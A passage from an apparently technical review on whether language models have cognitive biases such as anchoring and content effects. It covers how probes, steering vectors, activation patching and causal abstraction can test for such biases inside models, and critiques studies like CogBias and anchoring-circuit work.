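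Anchoring depended on whether the model knew the answer, and naming the experiment made little difference. That fits distorted processing, but when the quantity was invented, the anchor was also the only number the model could use. Sunk cost, the tendency to continue a project because of what one has already spent, never appeared, but the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects, which made the right choice rather easy.

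Bose ran most of these tests on one model, but also ran the conformity test on two Llama models. Without a persona, the Llama models hardly ever conformed, even when the prompt named the experiment. With a persona that valued group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials on the textbook version and 3.8% on the invented version, as we would expect if it had learned that particular experiment.

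A model that recognises an experiment doesn't always copy people's behaviour in it. *HumanStudy-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, includes the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another in the hope of getting some back. Two models usually identified the game but failed to reproduce people's behaviour. In another experiment, gpt-oss-120b reproduced people's behaviour without identifying the study.

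### Why a copied bias may still be real

People pick up habits of judgment from those around them. Someone who refuses good bets because they grew up in a family that refused every bet is loss averse. We would not say that they only imitate loss aversion, because the habit persists when the family is absent, extends to bets the family never discussed and costs them money. If a model's copied bias is equally stable and also affects new problems, the fact that it was copied seems a poor reason to call it unreal.

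In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Berger and Dung (2026) explain in *Mask or Mind?* that a system has such states if attributing them helps predict its behaviour, much as in Dennett's intentional stance. They also discuss Chalmers's distinction between playing a character and realising one. If a model never drops a character, calling it role play adds nothing to our predictions, and on his account the model itself has the character's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

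A model can keep playing some characters more easily than others. *role playing vs self modelling*, a LessWrong post, compares the Assistant with John F. Kennedy. A model playing Kennedy could infer from its own outputs that something was wrong, since Kennedy couldn't have written code in every common programming language. The post argues that a model playing the Assistant encounters users, files and software that fit the role. The Assistant's biases could therefore last longer than Kennedy's.

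But researchers have to demonstrate that a bias is stable. A single abstract moved GPT-4o's λ from 1.09 to 1.785, so its attitude to losses was hardly settled. A copied bias may also lack the structure of the original. In the 2026 study *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, models told to act like people reproduced human biases, but in most cases they did not reproduce the way mental load changes those biases. Such a model may have a bias, but an explanation of the human bias won't apply to it.

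The perfect predictor described at the beginning isn't loss averse in general, because its attitude to losses changes with the author it is predicting. If a company turned it into an assistant that wrote as the same loss-averse person in every conversation, it would be reasonable to call the assistant loss averse.

### Tests that separate the three

An experiment on loss aversion could start with new bets in unfamiliar units, without naming the bias. The researchers would vary what the prompt reports about other people's choices, which character the model plays and how much the model loses by making a biased choice. If the loss-aversion coefficient λ changes with the reports, the model is copying. If it changes with the character, the bias probably belongs to the character. If it stays the same through all these changes, distorted processing is the best explanation.

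Each part of the experiment needs a control. Some prompts should attribute the reported choices to a random generator, because a model that still follows them isn't learning from people's behaviour. Some characters should have only a name, to separate the effect of playing someone from the effect of instructions about personality. The other descriptions should cover things like a person's job and daily life, without using words about risk. Persona effects transfer poorly between models, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment for each one.

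Bose proposes mislabelling the experiment, for example by telling the model it is in an anchoring experiment and then running a conformity test. If the model conforms after any mention of a psychology experiment, it may be acting as a typical participant. If it conforms only when the word "conformity" is used, it is more likely to be following the label.

Copying from training text is harder to test, because researchers can't remove that text by changing the prompt. Berger and Dung suggest removing all text by the kind of character in question from the pretraining data and checking whether the behaviour persists. For loss aversion, that would mean finding and deleting the writing of loss-averse people, which is impractical. Removing the scientific literature on loss aversion would be easier and would at least test whether the bias is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

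We may never be able to tell from behaviour whether a model's processing is distorted or the model is playing the same character in every situation. Berger and Dung think that anyone who still calls the second case role play has to say how it differs from really having the character's attitudes. They suggest looking for the difference in the model's internal activity, for instance by checking whether a representation of what the model wants changes when it plays someone else.

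## What would show that a bias exists inside a model

If a model's anchoring is more than a pattern in its answers, something in its internal activity should correspond to it. Researchers who have the model's parameters can try to read the bias from the activations, or they can alter the activations and see whether the answers become less biased. Both methods can seem to succeed when researchers have found something other than the bias.

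### Reading information from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. To look for anchoring, they could record the activations for 1,000 questions that come with an irrelevant number and 1,000 that don't, train a probe on most of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe calculates

score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

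where *h* is the activation vector, *w* a list of weights and *b* a constant. If the score is positive, the probe classifies the question as having an anchor.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, or about something that accompanies it. Questions with an anchor are longer, for example, so the probe might only be measuring length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, add that later layers may never use the information a probe finds. In the counting experiment with Qwen 2.5-32B, for instance, a probe could often read the right count from the activations when the model gave a wrong one.

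A complicated probe may also do much of the work itself. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme case of a language model that writes captions from the output of an image-recognition network. One could call the language model a probe, but its captions would depend heavily on its own abilities. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and compare:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels.

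A linear probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on the arbitrary ones has a selectivity of 35 points. A more complicated probe that scores 99% and 97% has a selectivity of only 2 points, so its higher accuracy is weaker evidence. This check does not control for length, because length correlates only with the real labels.

### Changing the activations

Researchers often represent a property as a direction, which they find by subtracting one average from another:

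*v* = average activation with the anchor − average activation without it.

Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the average is (3, 1) with an anchor and (1, 1) without, then *v* is (2, 0), so only the first number changes with the anchor. A new question with an anchor produces the activation (2.5, 4). Researchers can alter this activation in several ways and then let the model finish its computation:

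| Method | What researchers do | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | subtract a multiple of *v*, here half of it | (1.5, 4) |
| Erasure | remove everything that lies along *v* | (0, 4) |
| Activation patching | copy in the part along *v* from a run without the anchor, here 0.9 | (0.9, 4) |

With steering, researchers can vary the strength and see whether a larger change has a larger effect. But a strong vector can push activations to values the model never produces by itself, and the answers may change because of that disruption. Patching is less likely to cause this problem because the replacement activations come from a real run. If patching moves the estimate towards the model's answer without an anchor, the model was using the activations that were replaced. The result may still depend on which layer and token researchers choose to patch.

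Erasure tests whether the anchoring depends on the erased information. If the anchoring disappears, it probably depended on that information, unless the erasure also damaged something else. Barez and colleagues point out that if the anchoring persists, the model may have the same information elsewhere.

Failed steering is also ambiguous. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the differences between paired activations point in roughly the same direction and when the two groups separate clearly along *v*. If a model handled anchors for prices differently from anchors for dates, a direction that averaged the two might work badly for both.

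### Five tests for an internal bias

A bias label has a good claim to describe something inside a model if it passes five tests. For anchoring, they would be:

1. Reading: a probe can tell from the activations how strongly an anchor is affecting the model, even when the wording is new.
2. Changing: altering the activity that the probe reads makes the model anchor more or less.
3. Specificity: other alterations of the same size don't do this, and this one leaves other behaviour mostly alone.
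4. Prediction: measurements of the activity predict which questions, or which models, will show the most anchoring.
5. Structure: the parts of the activity affect one another as the label implies, for instance with an estimate that moves towards a number.

The reading and changing tests are easy to pass by accident, so the other three matter more. Passing all five would support the strongest of the four grades of claim, that researchers have identified a mechanism.

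*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a successful test of specificity. Raj computed directions for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On new questions, steering shifted the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels. Random vectors still barely changed the target behaviour when Raj strengthened them until they disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the behaviour directions did.

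But steering with these directions also lowered accuracy on a test of school mathematics by about 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only a quarter of the conditions. The hallucination direction worked when the models chose between two answers, but when they wrote free text, steering either towards or away from hallucination slightly increased it.

Specificity can also differ between models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested a vector meant to make a model perform a certain task. In Llama, the vector had an effect of 0.824, while comparison vectors of equal length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, it had an effect of 0.544, and three of the comparison vectors had slightly larger effects. The researchers then kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. Without steering, the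 models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. This suggests the vector promoted particular output words rather than making the model perform the task.

To test whether the internal measurement predicts behaviour, researchers could measure how far the anchor in each of 200 new questions moves the activations along *v*, and check whether the estimates move most on the questions where the activations do. Across models, they would expect a larger internal effect in Qwen3-8B than in gpt-oss-120b. The measurement should also predict better than a simpler rule, such as one that expects the most anchoring on the questions a model answers least accurately without an anchor.

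### Causal abstraction

The structure test requires an exact statement of what the label implies. Causal abstraction provides a formal way to compare such a statement with a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats a simple algorithm as a faithful description of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

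The main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the two results. For triangle-triangle and triangle-square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false".

A network might give the right answers without using this algorithm. To find out, researchers choose the part of the network that they think stores the result for the first pair. They run the network on an input whose first pair doesn't match, copy that part's activity and insert it while the network processes the original input. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to "true", because neither pair now matches. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which researchers use the algorithm to predict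 the result. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network's answer agrees with the prediction, so agreement on 180 of 200 swaps gives 90%. Perfect agreement is unlikely for a large language model, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as an approximate match.

For anchoring, an algorithm could have three variables: the model's own guess, the number in the prompt and the final estimate. In the earlier example of averaging on a logarithmic scale with a weight of 0.55, an anchor of 150 turned a guess of 100 into an estimate of 125. Researchers could replace the activity for the guess with activity from a question to which the model would have answered 1,000, and leave the anchor alone. The estimate should rise to

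1,000^0.45 × 150^0.55 ≈ 352.

If the anchor only makes similar numbers more likely to follow, the network may have no separate guess to replace, and the prediction should fail. Ordinary prompts can't easily settle this, because changing a prompt changes both the question and everything the model computes from it.

A serious weakness of the method is that someone has to choose the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. With a sufficiently flexible map, even untrained language models with random parameters reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue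 with "Mary".

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which may miss variables that a network stores in a nonlinear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found such a variable in a pretrained large language model, but most researchers have looked with linear maps, which weakens this evidence. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy. Researchers can therefore fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and compare its accuracy with that of the trained one.

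### Testing the directions in CogBias

In *CogBias*, Fan Huang, Songheng Zhang and colleagues looked for biases inside two open models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They sorted biases into four families: judgment (which includes anchoring), information processing, social stereotypes, and response habits such as choosing the first option.

In Huang and colleagues' first experiment, the biased prompts contained something meant to trigger a bias. The control prompts also had an instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts. Linear probes distinguished the two with over 99% accuracy, even in the first layers of the network, before the model has done much to process meaning. The researchers realised that the probes were detecting the instruction. Retraining the probes on shuffled labels had not revealed this, because accuracy dropped to about 50%, as it would have if the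 probes had detected a real bias.

In the second experiment, Huang and colleagues put guidance about the same heuristic in both prompts. For judgment biases, one prompt stated that earlier examples "often provide reliable indicators of future performance", and the other stated that they "do not reliably predict" it. Accuracy averaged 97.8%, ranging from 93.9% for social biases to 99.8% for judgment biases. The researchers conclude that the models represent the biases themselves.

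The probe's high accuracy doesn't show whether the model is using the heuristic. The prompts differ in wording, and the probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. High accuracy therefore shows that the model distinguishes advice to trust a heuristic from advice to distrust it, which we would expect of any model that understands the sentences. Accuracy was also nearly perfect in most layers, and for social biases in Llama it peaked in layer 2 of 80. Huang and colleagues had treated high accuracy in early layers as a warning sign in their first experiment. A better probe would compare questions on which the trigger changed the model's answer with similarly worded questions on which it didn't.

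On the changing test, subtracting the directions reduced the bias scores (the share of answers that count as biased) by 26–32%. But steering can also damage a model so much that its score becomes meaningless. In a preliminary test, accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 100% to 6.7% at a steering strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 or more.

Huang and colleagues later tested the steered models on 25 benchmarks. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average, but at a steering strength of 0.1, which reduced its bias scores by only 5–9%. The larger reductions needed strengths between 1.6 and 3.0, so these results don't show whether they would lower Llama's benchmark performance more. Qwen lost 19.0 points on average with the judgment direction and 10.8 with the information-processing direction, at strengths of about 2.

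For the specificity test, Huang and colleagues repeated the steering with 100 random directions of the same length. The table shows how far each kind of direction lowered the bias score, in percentage points, at a strength of 1.5:

| Family | Llama, learned | Llama, random | Qwen, learned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 12.1 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Information processing | 11.6 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
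| Social | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Response | 13.0 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 12.2 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three of them. Directions at right angles to the learned ones also worked about equally well. Huang and colleagues put the overall advantage of the learned directions at 1.6% and call it systematic, but the averages in the table differ by only about 0.7 points.

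A direction from one family also worked on the others. It lowered the bias score by 0.14 in its own family and by 0.13 elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.61). Barez and colleagues measure specificity as

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / sum of the effects on the target and comparison behaviours,

with every effect counted as positive. For an average direction in this experiment, that gives 0.14 / (0.14 + 3 × 0.13) = 0.26. A direction with exactly the same effect on all four families would score 0.25.

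Huang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a "broad basin", a large region of activations in which the model is less biased. On this view, many directions lead into the region, and the learned ones are a sensible place to start. Another interpretation is that any large enough disturbance interferes with whatever makes the model respond to the trigger, so the learned directions have no special connection with bias. They acknowledge that the controls are consistent with this second interpretation.

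Adding the directions as well as subtracting them could help decide between the two interpretations. If a direction represents a bias, adding it should make the model more biased. If the effect comes from disturbance, adding it should reduce the bias score about as much as subtracting it. The main experiment only subtracted the directions, at strengths from 0 to 3. Until someone runs this comparison, disturbance is the better explanation because it accounts for the same results with fewer assumptions. Raj's results show that steering with a difference of averages can beat random directions, so the failure to do so here was not inevitable. The difference in method may partly explain the different results, since Raj computed the directions from opposite answers to the same question, whereas Huang and colleagues used different advice in the prompt.

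The probes also failed to transfer between models. A probe from one model was right 49.7% of the time on the other, which is no better than guessing, and the two models' directions for the same family were almost perpendicular. This is only weak evidence that the models represent the biases differently, because networks that start training from different random parameters can represent the same thing in different coordinates. A fair comparison would first have to match up the two sets of activations.

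As steering became stronger, the two models' bias scores fell along similar curves, with a correlation of 0.62. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models organise these biases in a similar way. But if any large disturbance lowers the scores, the curves should be similar anyway, so this is only a weak success on the prediction test. The directions also seem too coarse for the structure test. The judgment family alone covers 30 biases, including anchoring, loss aversion and the sunk-cost effect, so one direction for all of them can't match what any one label implies.

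### If no single part corresponds to the bias

Dennett's reply to Fodor suggests the objection that there may be nothing inside the model that resembles the bias. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high has no part that represents "two kilograms too high". It might have a weak spring, and someone explaining the error would measure the spring.

Part of this objection is easy to accommodate. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things and that representations may extend over several layers. A probe or a steering vector already combines thousands of numbers, so it can pick up something that no single neuron represents. Geiger and colleagues also let a variable in the algorithm summarise many small parts of the network, as inflation summarises many prices. Researchers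 can still test such a variable with interchange interventions if the rule for calculating it is simple enough to avoid the problem Sutter and colleagues identified.

A bias is harder to demonstrate when no variable represents it, not even a distributed one. In the averaging account of anchoring, the network represents a guess and a number, and its fixed parameters give the number too much weight. That weight causes the anchoring, so the network need not represent the bias itself anywhere. Researchers should therefore look for the guess and the number rather than an "anchoring direction", swap each of the two separately, and check whether the estimates change by the amount that the weight predicts.

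It is also possible that a thousand components each raise the logit of the option nearest the anchor by 0.001. To find out, researchers could replace the activity of some components with their activity from a run without the anchor, and calculate the share of the effect that disappears:

necessity = 1 − (anchoring that remains / original anchoring).

If the bias is spread evenly, any 20 of the 1,000 components should account for about 2% of it, and any 500 for about half. If one set of 20 accounts for 80%, the bias is fairly concentrated. Barez and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison with random sets of the same size. For a widely spread bias, a good explanation would predict the total effect on new questions by adding up the small contributions, even though no single component could be called "anchoring".

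The objection therefore changes which evidence researchers should look for, but they still need evidence. The *CogBias* results count against the idea that its directions represent particular biases. They don't show that the models' answers are unbiased. They also don't support the view that the biases belong to the whole system, because random directions could also work on a bias with a single, fragile source.

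## Anchoring and content effects traced inside models

Unlike *CogBias*, other studies have traced one bias at a time through the network, with the most progress on anchoring and content effects.

### A slot machine and nine options

In a 2026 experiment, Owusu and colleagues used 100 estimation questions from a public collection of anchoring studies. Each prompt opened with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine stopping at some number. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the number was 15 in one version and 49 in the other. The model then chose from nine lettered options, which always included the right answer and both anchors. In the control prompts, a string of Xs with the same token count replaced the number, so a difference in length couldn't explain the results. The researchers also varied the order of the options.

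To trace the effect through the network, they needed to express it as a single quantity at the moment of answering. They chose

*m* = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor's option.

A fall in *m* means the model favours the anchor's option more, relative to the correct one. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a high anchor lowered *m* by 2.29 on average, which divides the odds of the correct option over the anchor's option by about ten. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered *m* by only 0.31.

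The researchers then checked whether *m* falls most on the questions where the model's expected answer moves furthest towards the anchor. For high anchors, the rank correlation was 0.73 in base Qwen, 0.75 in base Llama and 0.60 in tuned Qwen, but only 0.18 in tuned Llama. For low anchors, it was between 0.29 and 0.47. In Llama, tuning also increased the average fall in *m* after a high anchor from 0.31 to 1.41, yet nearly halved the average movement of the answers. A circuit for *m* in tuned Llama is therefore only loosely related to anchoring.

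The number of options matters too. With nine options, tuned Qwen's answers moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of the questions. With two options, they did so on 2%, and on average they moved away from the high anchor. Base Llama's rate varied much less, from 87% with two options to 85% with nine.

### Which connections carry the anchor

Owusu and colleagues treat the network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The edges are connections that carry one component's output to a later component.

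A network has too many edges to patch one by one, so the researchers estimated each edge's importance. They multiplied the change in its activity between the control and anchored prompts by the sensitivity of *m* to that activity. A more careful version averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts.

They then tested whether the top-ranked edges really carry the effect. They ran the control prompt, left those edges alone and replaced all other activity with activity from the anchored prompt. The result is a score called faithfulness:

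faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(anchored)] / [*m*(control) − *m*(anchored)].

If *m* is 3 in the control run, 1 in the anchored run and 2.8 when 5% of the edges keep their control activity, faithfulness is (2.8 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.9. The researchers calculated faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and summarised each method by the area under the resulting curve.

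For high anchors in base Qwen, the area was 0.923 for edges and 0.490 for nodes without averaged sensitivities, and 0.965 for edges and 0.657 for nodes with them. The gap between the best edge method and the simplest node method, 0.965 to 0.490, is therefore partly due to averaging. A ranking that recovered nothing at a circuit size of 50% would still score 0.25, because no sizes lay between 50% and 100%, and the triangle over that range has an area of ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Random sets of edges scored between 0.25 and 0.33.

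Even so, edges did better in all four models. Some advantage is expected, since edges divide the network more finely than nodes do, but the result still makes the search for a single "anchoring component" less promising. Connections between attention heads and MLP blocks make up about 5% of base Qwen's edges but about 30% of its top-ranked edges for high anchors, so the effect seems to depend on interactions between the two kinds of component.

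### Low anchors, high anchors and tuned models

Low and high anchors acted at almost exactly the same depths within each model. When the researchers added up the importance of the edges in each layer, the profiles for the two anchors correlated above 0.99. In the Qwen models, the important edges were mostly in the middle and late layers, while in the Llama models they came earlier and became rare after the middle layers.

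In each model, 66–71% of the top 5% of edges for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors, compared with about 5% expected by chance. More importantly, circuits found with one anchor also worked for the other. Their area scores were between 0.93 and 0.98, about the same as for circuits tested on the anchor used to find them.

The comparison between base and tuned models gave a different result. Their top 5% of edges overlapped almost as much, at 64–66%, but small circuits for low anchors often failed to transfer. In base Qwen, at 5% of edges, the model's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.917, while the circuit from tuned Qwen had 0.291. The same swap worked well for high anchors. Larger circuits also transferred, with area scores of at least 0.90. Tuning therefore seems to change which connections matter most, without creating an unrelated pathway. Since about two-thirds of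 the edges overlapped in both comparisons, overlap alone is poor evidence that two circuits do the same job.

None of this identifies the procedure that the circuit carries out. Information about the number has to travel from the slot-machine sentence to the answer whether the model adjusts from the anchor, treats it as a hint or just favours recent numbers. Because the anchor is always among the multiple-choice options, the model could also be matching the number in the prompt to the identical number in the list. That would also explain why the model uses the same connections for low and high anchors.

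Leaving the anchor's exact value out of the options would test whether the model is just matching numbers. If the prompt mentions 49, the highest option is 45 and the model still shifts upwards, it is doing more than that. Owusu and colleagues acknowledge that free answers may work differently from multiple choice, so the circuits also need testing with free answers.

### Why confident models anchor less

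In an earlier behavioural study, Owusu and Feldman found that anchoring depends on a model's confidence. Models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, and unsure models were susceptible even when they were accurate. Anchoring is therefore not simply a sign that a model doesn't know the answer.

The softmax function would produce this pattern even if the anchor always had the same effect inside the network. In this example with two options, the anchor always reduces the favourite's lead by 1 logit:

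| Favourite's lead without anchor | Lead with anchor | Favourite's probability without anchor | Probability with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% |

The confident model changes its answer much less than the unsure one. The same could have happened in Llama. If tuning gave its top options larger leads, a bigger fall in *m* could change its answers less.

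A model that sensibly averaged its own guess with the number would also anchor less when it was confident, because it would give the number less weight. The change in its logits should then usually shrink as its confidence grows, whereas in the table the change stays at 1. Researchers could check this by comparing the change in *m* on questions where the model is confident with the change on questions where it isn't.

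### Earlier attempts to trace anchoring

Valencia-Clavijo measured the anchor's contribution without examining the models' internals. He divided each prompt into four parts, one of which was the anchor, and computed the log-probability of every answer from 0% to 100% under all 16 combinations of parts. The anchor's contribution to an answer is the average change in log-probability from adding the anchor to each combination of the other parts. In GPT-Neo-125M, high anchors often raised the estimate but had a smaller contribution than low anchors.

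These results seem to conflict because he averaged the contribution over all 101 answers. Suppose an anchor raises the log-probability of every answer above 50% by 1 and lowers that of every answer below 50% by 1. The estimate rises a lot, but the average contribution is zero. The average mostly measures whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely as a reply, so we shouldn't expect it to track anchoring.

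Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, separated two kinds of anchoring that psychologists also distinguish. (This is not the Huang of *CogBias*.) In one, the model first says whether a quantity is higher or lower than the anchor, for instance whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates it. In the other, the prompt mentions an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114, before asking how much a pelican weighs. The table gives the share of questions that met the researchers' criteria for anchoring:

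| Model | After a comparison question | After an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because their criteria differ. For irrelevant numbers, Huang and colleagues counted large changes in either direction, so some of these cases may not be anchoring. Within each column, however, the larger models can be compared with the smallest one. They are much less affected by irrelevant numbers, but only somewhat less affected by comparison questions. This would make sense if they treat a user's question as a possible hint and a slot machine's number as noise.

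The two kinds of anchoring also responded differently to a prompt that made the model set out a standard for its answer and then reconsider it. For comparison questions, the share of anchored answers fell from 38.3% to 19.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 43.3% to 34.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. For irrelevant numbers, it rose from 29.0% to 33.3% in Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% in Qwen.

Huang and colleagues also patched activations in tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions. Restoring the activity at the anchor's tokens mattered only in the first half of the network, so they called anchoring shallow. The circuits that Owusu and colleagues found are consistent with this result for Llama but not for Qwen.

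### Measuring content effects

In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models, like people, reason better when logic and plausibility agree. Later researchers have mostly worked with syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) used 1,280 syllogisms that covered all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic. One valid syllogism with an implausible conclusion was "all canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats".

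They compare a model's accuracy on four groups of arguments:

content effect = ½ × [(valid and plausible − valid and implausible) + (invalid and implausible − invalid and plausible)].

When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, this was

½ × [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348.

With a chain of thought, it was

½ × [(0.987 − 0.931) + (1.000 − 0.867)] = 0.095.

A model that calls every argument valid scores zero, so the formula guards against that response bias.

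The effect varies widely between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measures it as accuracy when logic and plausibility agree minus accuracy when they conflict. This gap was positive in 12 of 14 models and averaged 10.8 percentage points. It was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect had almost disappeared from some strong models by the end of 2025, but Qwen3-Next 80B, which reasons before it answers, still had a gap of 28.0 points.

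Other results also show that written reasoning helps some models much more than others. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) scores models by multiplying accuracy by one minus the gap, so a model with 80% accuracy and a 30-point gap scores 56. A chain of thought raised this score from 50.8 to 81.7 in Qwen-2.5-7B but only from 30.2 to 34.3 in Mistral-7B. Maraia and colleagues suggest that the written steps can contain the same errors as a direct answer.

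### Two directions that partly coincide

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspected that models have trouble distinguishing "valid" from "true" internally. They computed a validity direction from the difference between the average activations before the answers "valid" and "invalid", and a plausibility direction from a separate task in which the model judged single statements true or false. For both directions, they sorted the activations by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, because they wanted to know what the model treats as valid or true.

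They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In their two main models, the validity and plausibility directions had a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. A similarity of 0.6 means an angle of about 53 degrees, which is close for vectors with thousands of numbers, because random ones are almost always nearly perpendicular. Directions for two control tasks, one about harmful requests and one about which of two categories is broader, had similarities of −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction.

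Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction could also reverse most judgments of validity, and doing the same with the validity direction could reverse most judgments of truth. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this could reverse more than 75% of the answers.

Both findings may instead arise because the plausibility direction pushes the model towards affirmative words in general, without affecting its judgment of the argument. "Valid" and "true" have similar meanings, as do "invalid" and "false". The researchers also measured the directions just before the answer, and steering worked only in late layers, where the network is close to choosing a word. The control tasks don't exclude this explanation, because "harmless" is much less similar to "valid" than "true" is. Asking the model to answer with arbitrary letters, and changing which letter means "valid",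 would help to separate the two explanations.

The link with behaviour is harder to explain by similar words. Bertolazzi and colleagues had 57 combinations of model and prompt, from ten models, and fitted the equation

content effect = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (for direct answers only).

The coefficient for similarity is statistically significant (p = 0.017), though its 95% interval is wide, from 0.100 to 1.014. At a similarity of 0.6, the equation predicts a content effect of 0.262 for direct answers and 0.074 with a chain of thought. Models in which the two directions lie closer together tend to confuse the two properties more, a kind of prediction that the directions in *CogBias* never clearly provided. However, this result comes from only three model families.

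### Why reasoning helps when the alignment stays

By the same equation, the similarity would have to fall by 0.188/0.557 = 0.34 to reduce the predicted content effect as much as a chain of thought does. But the similarity did not differ significantly between direct answers and answers after a chain of thought (p = 0.625), while the content effect did. This suggests that the alignment of the two directions does not fully explain the content effect.

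Bertolazzi and colleagues leave this open, but the arithmetic of confidence suggests an answer. Suppose the model adds up its evidence about validity and 0.6 times its evidence about plausibility, and converts the total into a probability with the softmax function. Let the plausibility evidence be +1 or −1. For a valid argument, the probability of answering "valid" is then:

| Evidence of validity | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion | Difference |
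|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.5) | 75% | 48% | 28 points |
| Strong (4) | 99% | 97% | 2 points |

The alignment factor, 0.6, is the same in both rows. Reasoning makes the content effect small because a written argument ending in "so the conclusion follows" is such strong evidence of validity that plausibility can no longer change the answer. The activations fit this explanation. Many of them lay near the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" when the model answered directly, but they formed tighter groups further from it when the model used a chain of thought.

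The account also allows for models like Mistral-7B, because if the written steps are wrong, they supply strong evidence for the wrong answer. Researchers could test the account by cutting a correct chain of thought short at different points. The content effect should grow as they remove more of the argument, while the alignment stays the same.

### What the corrections change

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate validity from plausibility. They subtracted the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task and added 1.5 times the result to one layer of Qwen2.5-32B. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and overall accuracy rose from 81.62% to 82.21%.

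That small rise in accuracy deserves attention. Overall accuracy here is the average over the four groups of arguments, and the content effect equals the gap between the groups where plausibility agrees with logic and those where it conflicts. One can therefore work out the accuracy on each side:

| Qwen2.5-32B | Plausibility agrees with logic | Plausibility conflicts with logic | Content effect |
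|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 99.0% | 64.2% | 0.348 |
| Direct answer with correction | 85.8% | 78.6% | 0.072 |
| Chain of thought | 99.3% | 89.9% | 0.095 |

The correction gained about 14 points on the conflicting arguments and lost about 13 on the others. It spread the errors more evenly but left their number almost unchanged, as one would expect if it removed both the help and the harm from plausibility. With a chain of thought, the content effect is similar but the logic improves. This supports the idea that plausibility influences the direct answer, and shows that a low content effect doesn't mean good reasoning.

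Maraia and colleagues got much larger gains by adding small networks, which they trained to predict the activation a model would have if letters replaced the words in a syllogism. Mistral-7B's score rose from 30.2 to 96.1. In every model, however, accuracy in English after this correction was 4% to 17% higher than on the versions with letters, which removing the content can't explain. The added networks may have learned to do some of the logic themselves, because the researchers used the correct answers in training to pull each activation towards examples with the same validity and away from those with the opposite validity.

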